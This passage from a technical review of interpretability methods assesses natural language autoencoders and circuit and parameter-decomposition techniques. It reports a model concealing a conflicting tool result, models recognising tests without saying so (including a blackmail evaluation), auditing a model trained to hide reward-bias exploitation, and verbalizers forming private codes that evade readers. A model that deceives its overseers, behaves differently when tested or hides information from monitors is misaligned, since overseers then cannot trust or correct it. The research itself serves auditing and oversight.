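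In another case, a user asked Opus to run code for a calculation whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the code-execution tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that Opus had worked out the answer in advance and was relying on it. The team checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an output. In the graph, features for the precomputed answer contributed more than those for the tool's result.

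### Unspoken awareness of being tested

A model may suspect that it is being tested even if its output doesn't mention it. To measure this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's transcripts and had the verbalizer describe the activations at those tokens. A second model judged whether each description referred to a test, and a single positive judgement marked the whole transcript as test-aware. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with this judge 97% of the time.

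Marking transcripts in this way could produce many false alarms. If each description had a 0.5% chance of a false positive, 22% of transcripts would count as aware of being tested. The team therefore applied the same procedure to 50 transcripts of real use from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. It marked two, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. It marked more than 5% of transcripts on ten of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports rates of 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding, 26% for the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and under 1% for ordinary conversations.

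The researchers also tried to directly change the model's suspicion that it was being tested. Adding a vector associated with being tested to the model's activations raised measured awareness on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered awareness on all six. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on every one, though several of the differences were within the noise.

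These results show that the descriptions track some difference between tests and real use. But as Šekrst and Geld point out, a state that encoded only that a prompt was artificial or formatted like a benchmark would respond in the same way. This is a real possibility because the judge counted phrases like "Consistent with swebench task format" as awareness, and a model can recognise a familiar kind of problem without suspecting that it is being tested.

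The measure can also miss awareness of being tested. In a test of whether Opus would blackmail an engineer, it counted fewer transcripts as aware than the number in which Opus explicitly stated its suspicion. The measure samples only fifty tokens from a long response, but even the descriptions of tokens next to such a statement did not reflect the suspicion. The percentages are therefore useful for comparing evaluations, but not for estimating how strongly a model believes it is being tested.

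### Auditing a deliberately misaligned model

Researchers had previously trained a version of Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented Oxford study. The study described 52 biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, supposedly shared by reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Further training taught this version of Haiku to act on 47 of the biases while hiding the reason.

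Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an auditing agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigate this model. The agent could talk to the model and use other tools that varied by condition. It succeeded if it established in its report that the model knew its habits exploited documented flaws in reward models. According to Anthropic, agents with a natural language autoencoder succeeded 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data, compared with less than 3% for agents with other tools. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help.

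Autoencoders also raised the win rate when the agent could search all the training data. They made no difference when it could search only the pretraining data, because it found the invented study there almost immediately. They did not significantly increase the number of odd habits the agent discovered, but they helped it connect those habits to a common cause.

The gain is real but modest, since an agent with the new tool still failed at least 85% of the time. Two features of the design also favoured the tool. The team found that an earlier grading scheme gave too little credit to evidence from a model's internals, and added a clause to correct this. The change was reasonable, but it helped the autoencoder, which supplies that kind of evidence. The verbalizer also began as a copy of the misaligned model, so its own weights already contained the invented study. It may have drawn on those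 weights to mention the study when describing a recipe, even if the activation held only a preference for chocolate. The clue would still help an auditor, but it would be weaker evidence of what the activation contained.

The explanations also depended on the layer the autoencoder was trained on. Explanations from a layer just before the middle of the network mentioned reward models, while those from a layer two thirds of the way through named individual biases but not what connected them.

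### Chalnev's version

Chalnev's *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles* uses the same round trip on the middle layer of Qwen3-8B, but with a different warm start. He first trained the verbalizer on about 50,000 examples, some from LatentQA and some in which it had to produce the text around an activation. He then trained it with reinforcement learning for 4,000 steps, using four descriptions for each activation and a KL penalty against the original model.

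The rebuilt vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the originals, which was enough to pick out the right activation from a pool of 1,000 in 95.7% of cases. But the descriptions often kept the outline of a situation and changed the details. For example, the verbalizer described a passage about Alice giving apples to Bob as one about Sarah giving away marbles.

Linear probes beat the descriptions on all six of his classification tasks. A probe on the last token identified sentiment correctly 88.5% of the time, compared with 72.5% for a language model reading the description. For identifying the language of a text, the probe's accuracy was 99.5% and the language model's was 50.7%, which rose to 78.5% after training on multilingual text. On sums with two-digit answers, a probe could always read the first digit of the answer from the activation, but only 52% of the descriptions contained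 it.

Chalnev concludes that the loss rewards guessing the context more than describing the activation. He adds that a verbalizer that recovers a maths problem could solve it while writing, so a correct answer in the description doesn't prove that the target had computed it. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, found a similar limit in two of the autoencoders Anthropic released. Their descriptions were good enough to identify the right conversation but barely helped to distinguish a true account of it from a similar false one.

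### Reading fine-tuned copies

Auditors will often want to examine fine-tuned copies of a model, but training a new autoencoder for each copy would take too much compute. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied existing verbalizers to 12 models, each fine-tuned to hide one of three secret words. The descriptions included the right word at 14% to 27% of positions. This is good evidence that a verbalizer can do more than reconstruct the target model's input, because models with different secrets were given the same text.

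In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) measured how fine-tuning a model affects reconstruction. The FVE rose by about 0.1 for copies of Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned to hide a secret word, but fell by 0.24 to 0.39 for similar copies of Llama-3.3-70B on prompts related to the secret. The autoencoder was useless for a version of Qwen that had been heavily trained further on code.

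They also subtracted the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's and asked for a description of the difference. Because this is an unusual input, they first checked that verbalizers can handle arithmetic on activations, using word analogies such as king − man + woman. With activations from the words themselves, 80% to 87% of descriptions named the expected fourth word. In cases where the third word's activation alone never produced the answer, the combined vector still produced it 77% to 82% of the time.

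The differences revealed most of the secret words. In a harder test, an agent had to work out what kind of bad advice three models had trained on, and its reports were graded from 1 to 5. The agent averaged 2.67 with the autoencoder's descriptions, 3.18 with an activation oracle and 3.55 with a method that needs no training. An agent that could only question the models scored 1.80. Giving the verbalizer extra reward for naming secret words raised the share of descriptions that named the right one from 9.2% to 35.8% on unseen Qwen models, but only from 5.9% to 10.0% on Gemma.

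### More input and longer training

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, retrained the method on Qwen3-8B and looked for information that the target can't easily report. They asked Qwen to judge when a book was written, a writer's native language and a blogger's age. Qwen was nearly always more accurate when it read descriptions of its activations than when it read the text. This partly answers the objection that reading the text would work just as well. However, some of the advantage may come from the warm start, because a stronger Claude model wrote the summaries. The advantage also shrinks with better targets, since Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone.

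The researchers then gave the verbalizer activations from 28 layers, while the reconstructor still had to rebuild the activation from only one. The descriptions became more sensitive to concepts injected at an early layer. Adding a weighted average of activations from earlier tokens improved the dating of books but little else. A short final phase of training that rewarded accurate statements reduced false claims.

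To reduce the work of reading long transcripts, Bazzani and Mossing averaged the activations over a window of tokens and described the average. How well this works depends on what the auditor is looking for. Secret words became harder to find as the window grew, because they showed up mainly at the start of the model's reply. Signs that Qwen internally represented a result as invented became easier to find as the window grew, up to the length of the invented passage.

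Longer training had mixed effects. Every score improved sharply in the first 100 iterations. Over the next 400, the descriptions got better at revealing secret words and injected concepts. They got worse at dating books and at naming a plausible method for a maths problem, even though reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suspect that training replaces details useful to an auditor with details more useful for rebuilding the vector.

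Another score measured whether a description could show that a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. It stayed nearly flat after the early gains, whatever the researchers changed, and they suggest that the activation may not contain this information. Denamganaï ran a similar test on two other models and found that a linear probe could detect the hint's influence from the activation, although the descriptions never mentioned the hint. In those models, at least, the activation contained the information, but training had not taught the verbalizer to report it.

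## False claims and hidden codes in reconstruction-trained explanations

A natural language autoencoder can rebuild an activation accurately from a description that is largely false. In the example network, the activation (h1, h2) is always (1, 0) or (0, 1) after rescaling. Suppose x1 is 2 and x2 is 1.5, and the verbalizer writes "the first number is larger, by 3", when the real difference is 0.5. The reconstructor needs only the first half of the sentence and can learn to ignore the rest, so the loss is zero despite the error.

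Now suppose the verbalizer writes "the second number is larger" when the first is larger, and "the first number is larger" when the second is. The reconstructor can learn to swap the two sentences back, so the loss is zero again even though every description is false. The two models are using English sentences as a private code, in which the false descriptions carry all the information.

### Claims that cost nothing

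Šekrst and Geld describe the first problem by dividing a description into two parts. One part identifies the activation, for instance by linking it to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately". The other is a claim about what the activation does, for instance that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the first part is enough to locate the vector, someone could replace the second with the claim that the model is guessing the reader's social class. The score would change only as much as the new wording changed the reconstructed vector.

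Ordinary training allows a lot of text that contributes little or nothing to reconstruction. *NLA explanations can be shortened* describes training autoencoders for Qwen3-8B with a small penalty for each token in the description. The descriptions became about 40% shorter, and the fraction of variance explained (FVE) fell by only 0.015. With half that penalty, they became 28% shorter and the FVE did not fall.

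### How many claims are false

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 autoencoder on ordinary text and had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract and judge every claim about that text in the resulting descriptions. Haiku found support for 64% of claims about themes, 28% of claims that named something and 24% of claims about details such as quotations. Most of the false claims were close to the truth. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a real source, the Joseon Wangjo Sillok, that the passage did not mention.

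The team described each of the last ten tokens of a text and counted how often a claim about the final token also appeared in the descriptions of the earlier ones. True claims were more likely to recur than false ones. Checking for recurrence is therefore useful for filtering out random inventions, but it would not catch systematic errors, which would also recur.

The team also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, deleting true claims did more damage than deleting false ones, and deleting related false claims did more damage than deleting unrelated ones. The pattern was too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true. Šekrst and Geld argue that the reconstructor responds to closeness rather than truth. An explanation that names the wrong king of the right dynasty still produces roughly the right vector, so correcting the name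 would reduce the loss only slightly.

This would explain why more training didn't help. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat, while the quality of the writing declined steadily. Accuracy did fall in the earlier experiment that retrained the method on Qwen2.5-7B with altered warm starts. With normal summaries, the share of claims that a judge found plausible dropped from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% at the end. With deliberately false summaries, the final share was 0.7%, even though, as Denamganaï points out, the two autoencoders had almost the same FVE. Qwen2.5-7B is a small, old model, so the percentages may not carry over to larger ones, but the comparison between the two runs is harder to dismiss.

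### Changing one claim at a time

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, changed claims instead of deleting them. If z is a description and z′ is the same description with one claim changed to an incompatible one, the claim counts as grounded when

r(z) − r(z′) > τ

Descriptions from the released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.84 for reconstruction, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But only 2.1% of 1,517 specific claims were grounded at a threshold of 0.05, and 4.2% at 0.02.

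The result means a high score is almost no evidence for the specific claims in a description, though an ungrounded claim can still be true. Dingeto treats the 2% grounded share as a lower bound because the method is insensitive. A related check detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time, but a crude correction for this would still leave the share below 8%. The edits also have to leave the surrounding text unchanged. A different editing model often rewrote that text, which inflated the grounded share about sevenfold.

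The details may not be in the activation. Linear probes recovered specific facts about 6% of the time after correcting for chance, compared with 18% for the general subject. A probe can miss information that the network stores in a more complicated way, but if a detail is absent, a verbalizer that has learned to write specific, fluent paragraphs has to make one up.

When Dingeto rewarded the verbalizer for grounded claims, the reward rose, mostly because the verbalizer restructured its sentences, but the share of grounded claims did not change. Rewarding true claims looks more promising. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* reports that adding a fact-checking reward on Qwen 3.6-27B reduced false names while preserving the information needed for reconstruction. However, the reward only checks for exact matches with the text, so it encourages the verbalizer to copy names that a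 reader could already find in the input.

### Telling a true account from a near miss

Even if a description's individual claims are unreliable, it might help someone choose between rival accounts of what a model is processing. Denamganaï tested this on about 190 real conversations, split between Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 12B. For each conversation, a language model wrote a short, true account of one aspect of it and then eight fluent variants with one or two claims altered. A judge read the autoencoder's description of a single activation and tried to pick the true account.

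The wording of the accounts can give the answer away, so Denamganaï also measured how well the judge did with evidence from the wrong conversation. The reported gain is

gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor)

where the score is the average share of altered accounts that the true one outranks, and the floor is the same score with mismatched evidence. With a floor of 0.60, a gain of 12% would mean a score of about 0.65.

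| Evidence and task | Gain |
|---|---|
| Qwen: which conversation does the account describe? | 58–74% |
| Qwen: true account or altered one, from the description | 12% |
| Gemma: true account or altered one, from the description | about 25% |
| True account or altered one, from the transcript | 92–100% |

The first row covers several automatic scorers, some of which used the activation. Some of the gap between the description and the transcript may be unavoidable, because one activation need not contain every detail of a conversation. Methods other than autoencoders also have this weakness. An activation oracle's answer gave the judge a gain of 19%. The logit lens, which lists the words an activation would produce if it came from the network's last layer, gave at most 7%.

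### Codes that survive translation

Denamganaï also proves that reconstruction can never rule out a private code. Let V be the verbalizer, R the reconstructor, and σ any one-to-one rewriting of texts, such as swapping "first" and "second". Change the verbalizer so that it applies σ to everything it writes, and change the reconstructor so that it undoes σ before reading. The rebuilt activation is then

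R(σ⁻¹(σ(V(h)))) = R(V(h))

which is exactly what it was before. Every reconstruction score stays the same, while a person reading the text gets different claims. The proof concerns which pairs of models could exist. It doesn't show that training produces the bad ones, and the warm start and the KL penalty both push towards ordinary English.

To look for codes in practice, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote descriptions and measured the change in FVE. Paraphrasing them, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French caused only small drops, and the drops did not grow during training. Summarising the descriptions or removing their contradictions did more damage, but those changes also remove information. Dingeto ran a similar test on the released Qwen autoencoder:

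| Change to the description | Reconstruction score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 |
| Function words masked | 0.72 |
| Synonyms substituted | 0.70 |
| Words shuffled | 0.32 |
| Content words masked | 0.04 |

These tests are good evidence against codes that depend on punctuation, the order of bullet points or the choice between synonyms, but they can't rule out a code that uses false statements to carry information. If the verbalizer writes "the second number is larger" when the first is larger, a French translation will preserve the false statement, and a reconstructor that reads French will decode it just as well.

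Dingeto found codes of this kind in a setting where the truth was known. Small transformers learned to predict stories built from a template. Each story gives a person, a place and an object before the activation is read, and an activity and an ending after it. One story was about Mia in a forest with a compass. The verbalizer described Mia at a market with a mirror, and that description had a reconstruction score of 0.94. Changing "market" or "mirror" lowered the score by about 0.1, while changing the true name "Mia" lowered it by only 0.01. The score also depended on a false claim that Mia would go on to paint, although the activation was read before the story mentioned any activity and so could not contain it.

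Codes appeared in all five standard runs, across two kinds of story, even though the verbalizers were first trained on correct descriptions. To check that the codes were private conventions, Dingeto used a second reconstructor that had never trained with the verbalizer. For the parts of the story that carried codes, the share of grounded claims fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23. True claims stayed grounded, so the drop was not just due to the second reconstructor being less accurate overall.

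The template makes codes unusually easy to form because the verbalizer has to name an activity and an ending it can't know, while free text leaves it other options. Denamganaï tried a similar swap on the released autoencoders, using each one's reconstructor to compare accounts with the other's descriptions. Gemma's reconstructor did no worse on Qwen's descriptions than Qwen's own. For Gemma's descriptions, its own reconstructor had an advantage in some tests, which suggests some private convention. Codes therefore don't explain why descriptions of both models failed to separate true accounts from false ones. The swap could still miss a convention that both autoencoders picked up from their warm starts, since Claude wrote the summaries for both.

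### Does a description add anything to the text?

A description can also be true but reveal nothing about the target network if it only repeats the network's input. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* tested for this problem in LatentQA explainers and in Patchscopes, which inserts an activation into the prompt of a model that has not been trained to explain activations. It did not test natural language autoencoders.

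The first experiment used six kinds of factual question, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. On Llama 3.1 8B, the LatentQA explainer was right 64% of the time on average, and Patchscopes was right 38% of the time. The same model was also right 64% of the time when given only the original text and the question, without any activations. On Ministral 8B, this text-only baseline was more accurate than either method.

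The researchers then trained a model to reconstruct the input text from the activations, and had an ordinary Llama model answer from the reconstructed text. The Llama model got 82% of the currencies right, compared with 79% for the explainer that read activations. Good results on such questions are therefore not evidence that an explainer's answers reflect the target's own knowledge.

In one test with invented biographies, people's attributes fitted the stereotypes their names suggested, and the explainer named the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the attributes and trained the target on the new facts, accuracy fell to 3%. The explainer's answers matched the original stereotypes better than they matched what the target had learned. With wholly invented names and attributes, it got nothing right.

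A verbalizer can also add knowledge that the target lacks. When the researchers taught the biographies to the explainer but not to the target, the LatentQA explainer's answers matched the biographies 12% to 45% of the time. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so the lowest figure may be luck, but an explainer that relied only on the target's activations should have had no way to know the answers.

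Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their verbalizer could make inferences beyond the activation. They suspect it has less scope to do so than a model answering a follow-up question, because it receives one activation and not the whole conversation. That is reasonable, but one activation can still be enough to prompt an answer from memory.

There is a firm limit on what a description can add. Denamganaï shows that if the transcript settles whether a claim Y is true, then

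I(Y; description) ≤ I(Y; activation) ≤ I(Y; transcript)

where I measures how much one thing tells us about another. A description may be easier to use than the transcript, but on such questions it can't contain more. It can add information only about the network itself, such as a disposition acquired in fine-tuning. The secret words that verbalizers recovered from fine-tuned copies show that some information of this sort does get through. Giving different networks the same text, as that experiment did, is a good control.

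### What may never reach the text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also worry about the opposite error, in which an activation contains information that the verbalizer can't express. For example, a model with a planted backdoor may be unable to describe its trigger even when other methods can detect the trigger from the model's internals. Nobody knows how common such information is.

Dingeto's experiments contain a milder case. In the second kind of story, set in a marketplace, probes could recover some everyday facts, such as which shop a customer visited, from the activation 55% to 72% of the time. The verbalizer stated them correctly only 15% to 26% of the time. Such facts can easily be put into words, but the verbalizer had not learned to report them. A description that doesn't mention a hidden motive is therefore weak evidence that the motive is absent, whether or not motives can in principle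 be verbalized.

### Using descriptions as hypotheses

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues defend the method as a source of hypotheses. They recommend reading descriptions for themes, giving more weight to claims that recur, and checking anything important by other means. They followed this approach in their main cases, such as the replies in Russian. On this view, a high rate of false details is tolerable if the descriptions lead researchers to the right experiment faster than guessing would.

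Šekrst and Geld object that this advice works best where people need it least. Researchers can trace an ordinary habit to training data or test it by steering. But when a description concerns a concealed aim or a belief about being tested, a production model offers no record of the truth to compare it with. They are right that no such record exists, but a claim can still have testable consequences, and one without them has little value even as a hypothesis. For example, if a description attributes an answer to a hidden reward, then removing the reward from the prompt, or suppressing its representation, should change the answer.

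Šekrst and Geld propose a similar test. A researcher edits the part of a description about what the activation does, using the same method as the rabbit experiment. If the rebuilt vector doesn't change, the reconstruction score never supported that part. If it does change, the researcher steers the target with the difference between the original and new vectors and checks whether behaviour changes as the claim predicts.

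This test would rule out many empty claims, but passing it wouldn't prove a claim true, for the same reason that steering with edited reward descriptions didn't establish a belief. The researcher should also subtract the supposed state from the activation, check whether the behaviour disappears, and compare the result with the effect of similar-sized edits to unrelated claims.

They also recommend printing claims about what an activation does separately from claims that identify it, and marking the untested ones as hypotheses. They would report the error rate on checkable claims as a minimum for the error rate on the rest. That rate is a sensible starting point, but the rate on the rest could be lower.

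### Training the target to be readable

Dingeto's remedy is to change the target network instead of the verbalizer. The method, called RECAP, adds simple linear classifiers to the target during training. They read an activation and predict facts that the researchers have chosen in advance. The target then minimises

L = L_text + w · L_facts

where L_text is the usual loss for predicting text, L_facts is the classifiers' error and w sets its weight. This decodability supervision pushes the network to keep the chosen facts where a linear probe can find them. Afterwards, someone who doubts a claim can fit a new probe and compare its answer with the description.

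On the template stories, new probes recovered the chosen facts perfectly, and the text loss rose by only 0.001 nats. Verbalizers trained on these networks stated the facts correctly almost every time, and no codes appeared in any of the five main runs. Training the target to match its own reconstructions instead removed readable facts from its activations.

The results were more mixed on Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model. The chosen facts were whether each of 64 words had occurred in the recent text. The verbalizer's statements about these facts were correct 44% to 46% of the time, compared with 6% for a model without the extra training. A probe was much more reliable than the verbalizer's statements. It ranked true claims above false ones with an AUC of 0.965, compared with 0.823 without the extra training.

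Dingeto also tested the probe after replacing true words in the description with false ones, choosing the replacements that lowered the reconstruction score least. They lowered it about 87% less than random false words would have. The probe still separated true from false with an AUC of 0.952, while the ordinary model's probe fell to chance.

For 64 words, the added text loss was too small to distinguish from zero, but for 512 words it was 0.14 to 0.20 nats. The benefit did not extend to words outside the chosen set. Most of the benefit disappeared within 250 steps of further training without the classifiers, but applying them at every tenth step preserved most of it. Developers would therefore have to build the method into training and keep it running.

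The choice of facts is a bigger obstacle. The classifiers need correct labels, and so far these have come from the text, which an auditor can read anyway. Nobody has comparable labels for whether a model is concealing an aim. A fact that is easy to read from an activation also may not affect what the network does. When Dingeto replaced the activations that held the chosen facts, the model's behaviour barely changed.

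## Learning which components do the work

A written description can contain claims that the loss doesn't test. An explanation built from the target network's own parts leaves less room for untested claims, because researchers can run the chosen parts and compare their output with the full network's. Gradient descent can search for such explanations if each part can be partly included during the search.

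### Masks on connections

A learned mask gives every unit or connection a number between 0 (removed) and 1 (kept). The loss adds the mismatch with the full network to a penalty on whatever the mask keeps. In the example network, suppose that masks m1 and m2 multiply h1 and h2. The units are never active together, so the loss is

0.75(1 − m1)² + 0.75(1 − m2)² + λ(m1 + m2)

and for λ below 1.5 gradient descent settles at m1 = m2 = 1 − λ/1.5. When λ is 0.3, both masks end up at 0.8, a fractional answer to a yes-or-no question. Rounding at 0.5 solves the problem here. It keeps both units when λ is below 0.75 and drops both when λ is higher, which matches the earlier calculation with whole units. Nothing guarantees this in a network whose parts interact.

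Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, applied masks to the connections between a language model's attention heads and its MLP layers, which are the blocks of ordinary neurons. Every part of a transformer reads the sum of all earlier outputs, so each term in that sum can have its own mask:

input to part i = Σ [z_ji · y_j + (1 − z_ji) · ỹ_j]

Here y_j is the output of an earlier part j, and ỹ_j is its output on a corrupted prompt, for instance one with a different name. A mask of 0 therefore replaces the true signal with a misleading one. The loss is

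L = KL(full model ‖ circuit) + λ₁(t − s) + λ₂(t − s)²

where s is the share of connections removed and t is a target for that share. Without the KL term the circuit could be empty, and without the other terms it could be the whole model. Training also adjusts λ₁ and λ₂ to keep up the pressure towards the target. Bhaskar and colleagues draw the masks from a distribution that often gives exactly 0 or 1, and round any fractions at the end.

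One experiment compared Edge Pruning with two earlier methods on GPT-2 small, using the indirect-object task with 30 sentence templates. ACDC tests connections one at a time and removes those that have little effect. EAP uses gradients to estimate the effect of every connection at once. All the circuits below omit about 96.6% of the connections. The mismatch is the KL divergence from the full model. Choosing between the two names at random would give a mismatch of 0.69.

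| Method | Mismatch, 200 examples | Time | Mismatch, 100,000 examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | too slow to run | – |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

The advantage was smaller on simpler tasks. Edge Pruning also recovered the exact circuits of two transformers compiled from known programs. Its results on GPT-2 varied little with the random starting point.

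The largest test used CodeLlama-13B, a model with 3.9 million connections, on true-or-false logic puzzles. When the prompt gave instructions, a circuit of 1,041 connections scored 79.25%, compared with 82% for the full model. When the prompt gave worked examples, a circuit of 1,464 connections scored 87.25%, compared with 89.25% for the full model. The instruction circuit gave a different answer from the full model on 10% of the puzzles, so the match is less close than the accuracy scores suggest. The two circuits shared 653 connections, which alone scored 72.5% with instructions and 68.25% with worked examples, so the model probably handles both kinds of prompt similarly. But Bhaskar and colleagues could interpret only a small region of these circuits by hand, and they used 32 high-end chips to find them.

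### Directions as variables

A mask on units can't isolate a variable that is spread across several of them. Distributed alignment search can, but it needs a proposed algorithm to start from. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, designed it to replace a brute-force search through hand-picked groups of neurons. It works as follows:

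1. Choose a variable in the algorithm, a layer of the network and a number of dimensions k.
2. Run the network on two inputs and rotate the layer's activations with a matrix R.
3. Copy the first k rotated coordinates from the second run into the first, rotate back and finish the first run.
4. Make the same swap in the algorithm, and adjust R by gradient descent so that the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

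The network's weights stay fixed, and the loss is

L(R) = −Σ log p(algorithm's answer | network after the swap)

Suppose the proposed algorithm for the example network computes the distance between the inputs and then outputs it. The search should find the direction in which h1 and h2 rise together. In the earlier interchange intervention, the units were (0, 1.5) in the first run and (2.5, 0) in the second, and copying h1 alone gave an output of 4. Copying only the component along the shared direction changes the units to (0.5, 2) and gives an output of 2.5, as the algorithm predicts.

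*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) used the method to look for a proposed algorithm in Alpaca, an instruction-following language model. As *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) notes, the theory of causal abstraction doesn't specify which interventions to test, so a high score applies only to the kinds of swap the researchers chose.

Researchers also dispute whether the network uses the directions that the search finds. Suppose the example network had two more units. An idle unit always equals the distance |x1 − x2|, but its outgoing weight is 0. A dormant unit is 0 on every ordinary input, but its outgoing weight is 2. Now take the direction halfway between them. Copying the value along this direction from one run to another changes each unit by half the difference between the two runs' distances. The dormant unit's weight doubles that change,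 so the output becomes exactly the distance in the second run. The direction gets a perfect score, although neither unit affects the output on any ordinary input.

Copying each unit separately exposes the mistake, because neither copy has any effect. Ablation doesn't expose it, because holding the direction at its mean makes the output constant.

Makelov and colleagues described this kind of interpretability illusion in 2024, and Bhaskar and colleagues cite them in warning that a perfectly faithful circuit can still misrepresent the model's computation. Geiger, a co-author of the Makelov paper, later defended contrived maps. His defence may satisfy someone who wants to steer a model, but not someone who wants to know how it reaches its ordinary answers. A learned direction therefore needs a further check that it acts through a pathway that is active without the intervention.

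### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition divides the weights themselves, without needing a proposed algorithm. Let θ be all the network's weights in one long list. Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, trained a set of components P_c, each as long as θ, with three losses:

- Faithfulness is ‖θ − ΣP_c‖², which makes the components add up to the original weights. Without it, they could form a different network that happens to give the same outputs.
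- Minimality is the difference between the target's output and the output when only the k most important components are switched on. Without it, the weights could be cut up arbitrarily, with every piece needed on every input.
- Simplicity is the total rank of the matrices in the active components, where rank is the number of independent directions a matrix reads. Without it, one component could swallow the whole network. Rank changes in jumps, so training uses a smooth substitute.

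This attribution-based method uses gradients to choose the k components. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) lists the method's weaknesses. Every component takes as much memory as the target network, and gradients are often a poor guide to which components matter. The user also has to choose k in advance, and the method found the right components only for a narrow range of settings.

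Their stochastic method splits each weight matrix W into rank-one pieces called subcomponents:

W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ

Each subcomponent reads one direction, v_c, and writes one direction, u_c. A small trained network predicts its causal importance g on each input, from 0 (removable) to 1 (essential). Training then multiplies the subcomponent by

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. An essential subcomponent stays fully on, while a removable one can have any strength.

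The loss has four terms. The faithfulness term is the same as before. Stochastic reconstruction penalises any change in the output under these random ablations, which stops training from marking a necessary subcomponent as removable. A layerwise version ablates one layer at a time, because ablating everything at once gives a noisy signal. Importance minimality, Σgᵖ, penalises high importance. Without it, the simplest solution would be to give every subcomponent an importance of 1.

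The random strengths matter because subcomponents can cancel each other out. If one adds 5 to the output and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, so a test that always removes all the subcomponents judged unimportant together would make these two look removable. Removing only one changes the output by 5, which shows that they are not.

### Results on toy models

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey tested the method on small networks whose mechanisms they thought they knew. One stored five features in two dimensions. Training began with 20 subcomponents but used only five, which pointed in the same directions as the five columns of the weight matrix. Their lengths were within about 1% of the columns' lengths, whereas the attribution-based method had made them about 10% too short. The result held across random seeds.

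In a second version of this network, the researchers inserted a layer that passed its two-dimensional input on unchanged. The stochastic method described this layer with two subcomponents, which is the minimum. The attribution-based method failed on this network.

A harder network computed 100 functions with only 50 neurons. The method found 100 subcomponents in the weights leading into the neurons, one for each function, and 50 subcomponents that acted as a single block in the weights leading out. The attribution-based method had split the outgoing weights into about 100 parts, one per function, and Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey now think that split was wrong. They may well be right, but they were originally unsure which answer to expect, so this case is a poor test of whether the method recovers a known truth.

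The result also depended on the importance penalty. Several subcomponents were active for the same function when the penalty was too low, and the outgoing weights split into roughly one part per function when it was too high. The researchers later traced most of this splitting to a programming choice that let masks go below zero.

### Worst-case ablations on a language model

In a language model, random ablations can miss a rare combination that ruins the output. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, found that decompositions trained only on random ablations could do worse than random guessing under badly chosen ones. Their adversarial parameter decomposition, called VPD, therefore uses gradient ascent to look for the ablations that do the most damage. Its loss is

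L = 0.5·L_adversarial + 0.5·L_stochastic + 0.0002·L_importance + 0.0001·L_frequency + 10⁷·L_remainder

| Term | What it penalises | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Output changes under the most damaging ablations found | Hidden dependence on parts marked removable |
| Stochastic | Output changes under random ablations | Stalling early in training, or neglecting the average case |
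| Importance | Total importance on each token | Marking everything as essential |
| Frequency | Subcomponents that are important on many tokens | Packing unrelated mechanisms into one subcomponent |
| Remainder | Weights that the subcomponents don't cover | Leaving part of the computation out of the explanation |

The remainder is the difference between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents. VPD treats it as an extra component that must always be removable.

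The example network shows why the frequency term is needed. The weights into h1 are (1, −1) and those into h2 are (−1, 1). Together they form a rank-one matrix, so a single subcomponent can hold both. Take 100 inputs, with x1 larger in half of them. A single subcomponent matters on all 100, while separate subcomponents for h1 and h2 matter on 50 each. The importance term is 1 per input in both cases, so it gives no reason to separate them. The frequency term is

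L_frequency = (1/N) Σ s_c log₂(1 + s_c)

where N is the number of inputs (tokens, in a language model) and s_c is the subcomponent's total importance across them. It comes to log₂ 101 = 6.66 for the single subcomponent and log₂ 51 = 5.67 for the separate ones, so training now favours the split.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, leaving out the weights that convert tokens to vectors and back. They started with 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 stayed in use, and an average of 205 were active on each token.

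The target model's loss on text was 2.71. With every subcomponent switched on and the remainder removed, it was 2.72. The loss rose to 2.84 under random ablations and to 2.94 when the researchers kept only the subcomponents with some importance. The target model had reached a loss of 2.94 after 12% of its training, so a good deal of what it learned depends on parts labelled unimportant in the explanation.

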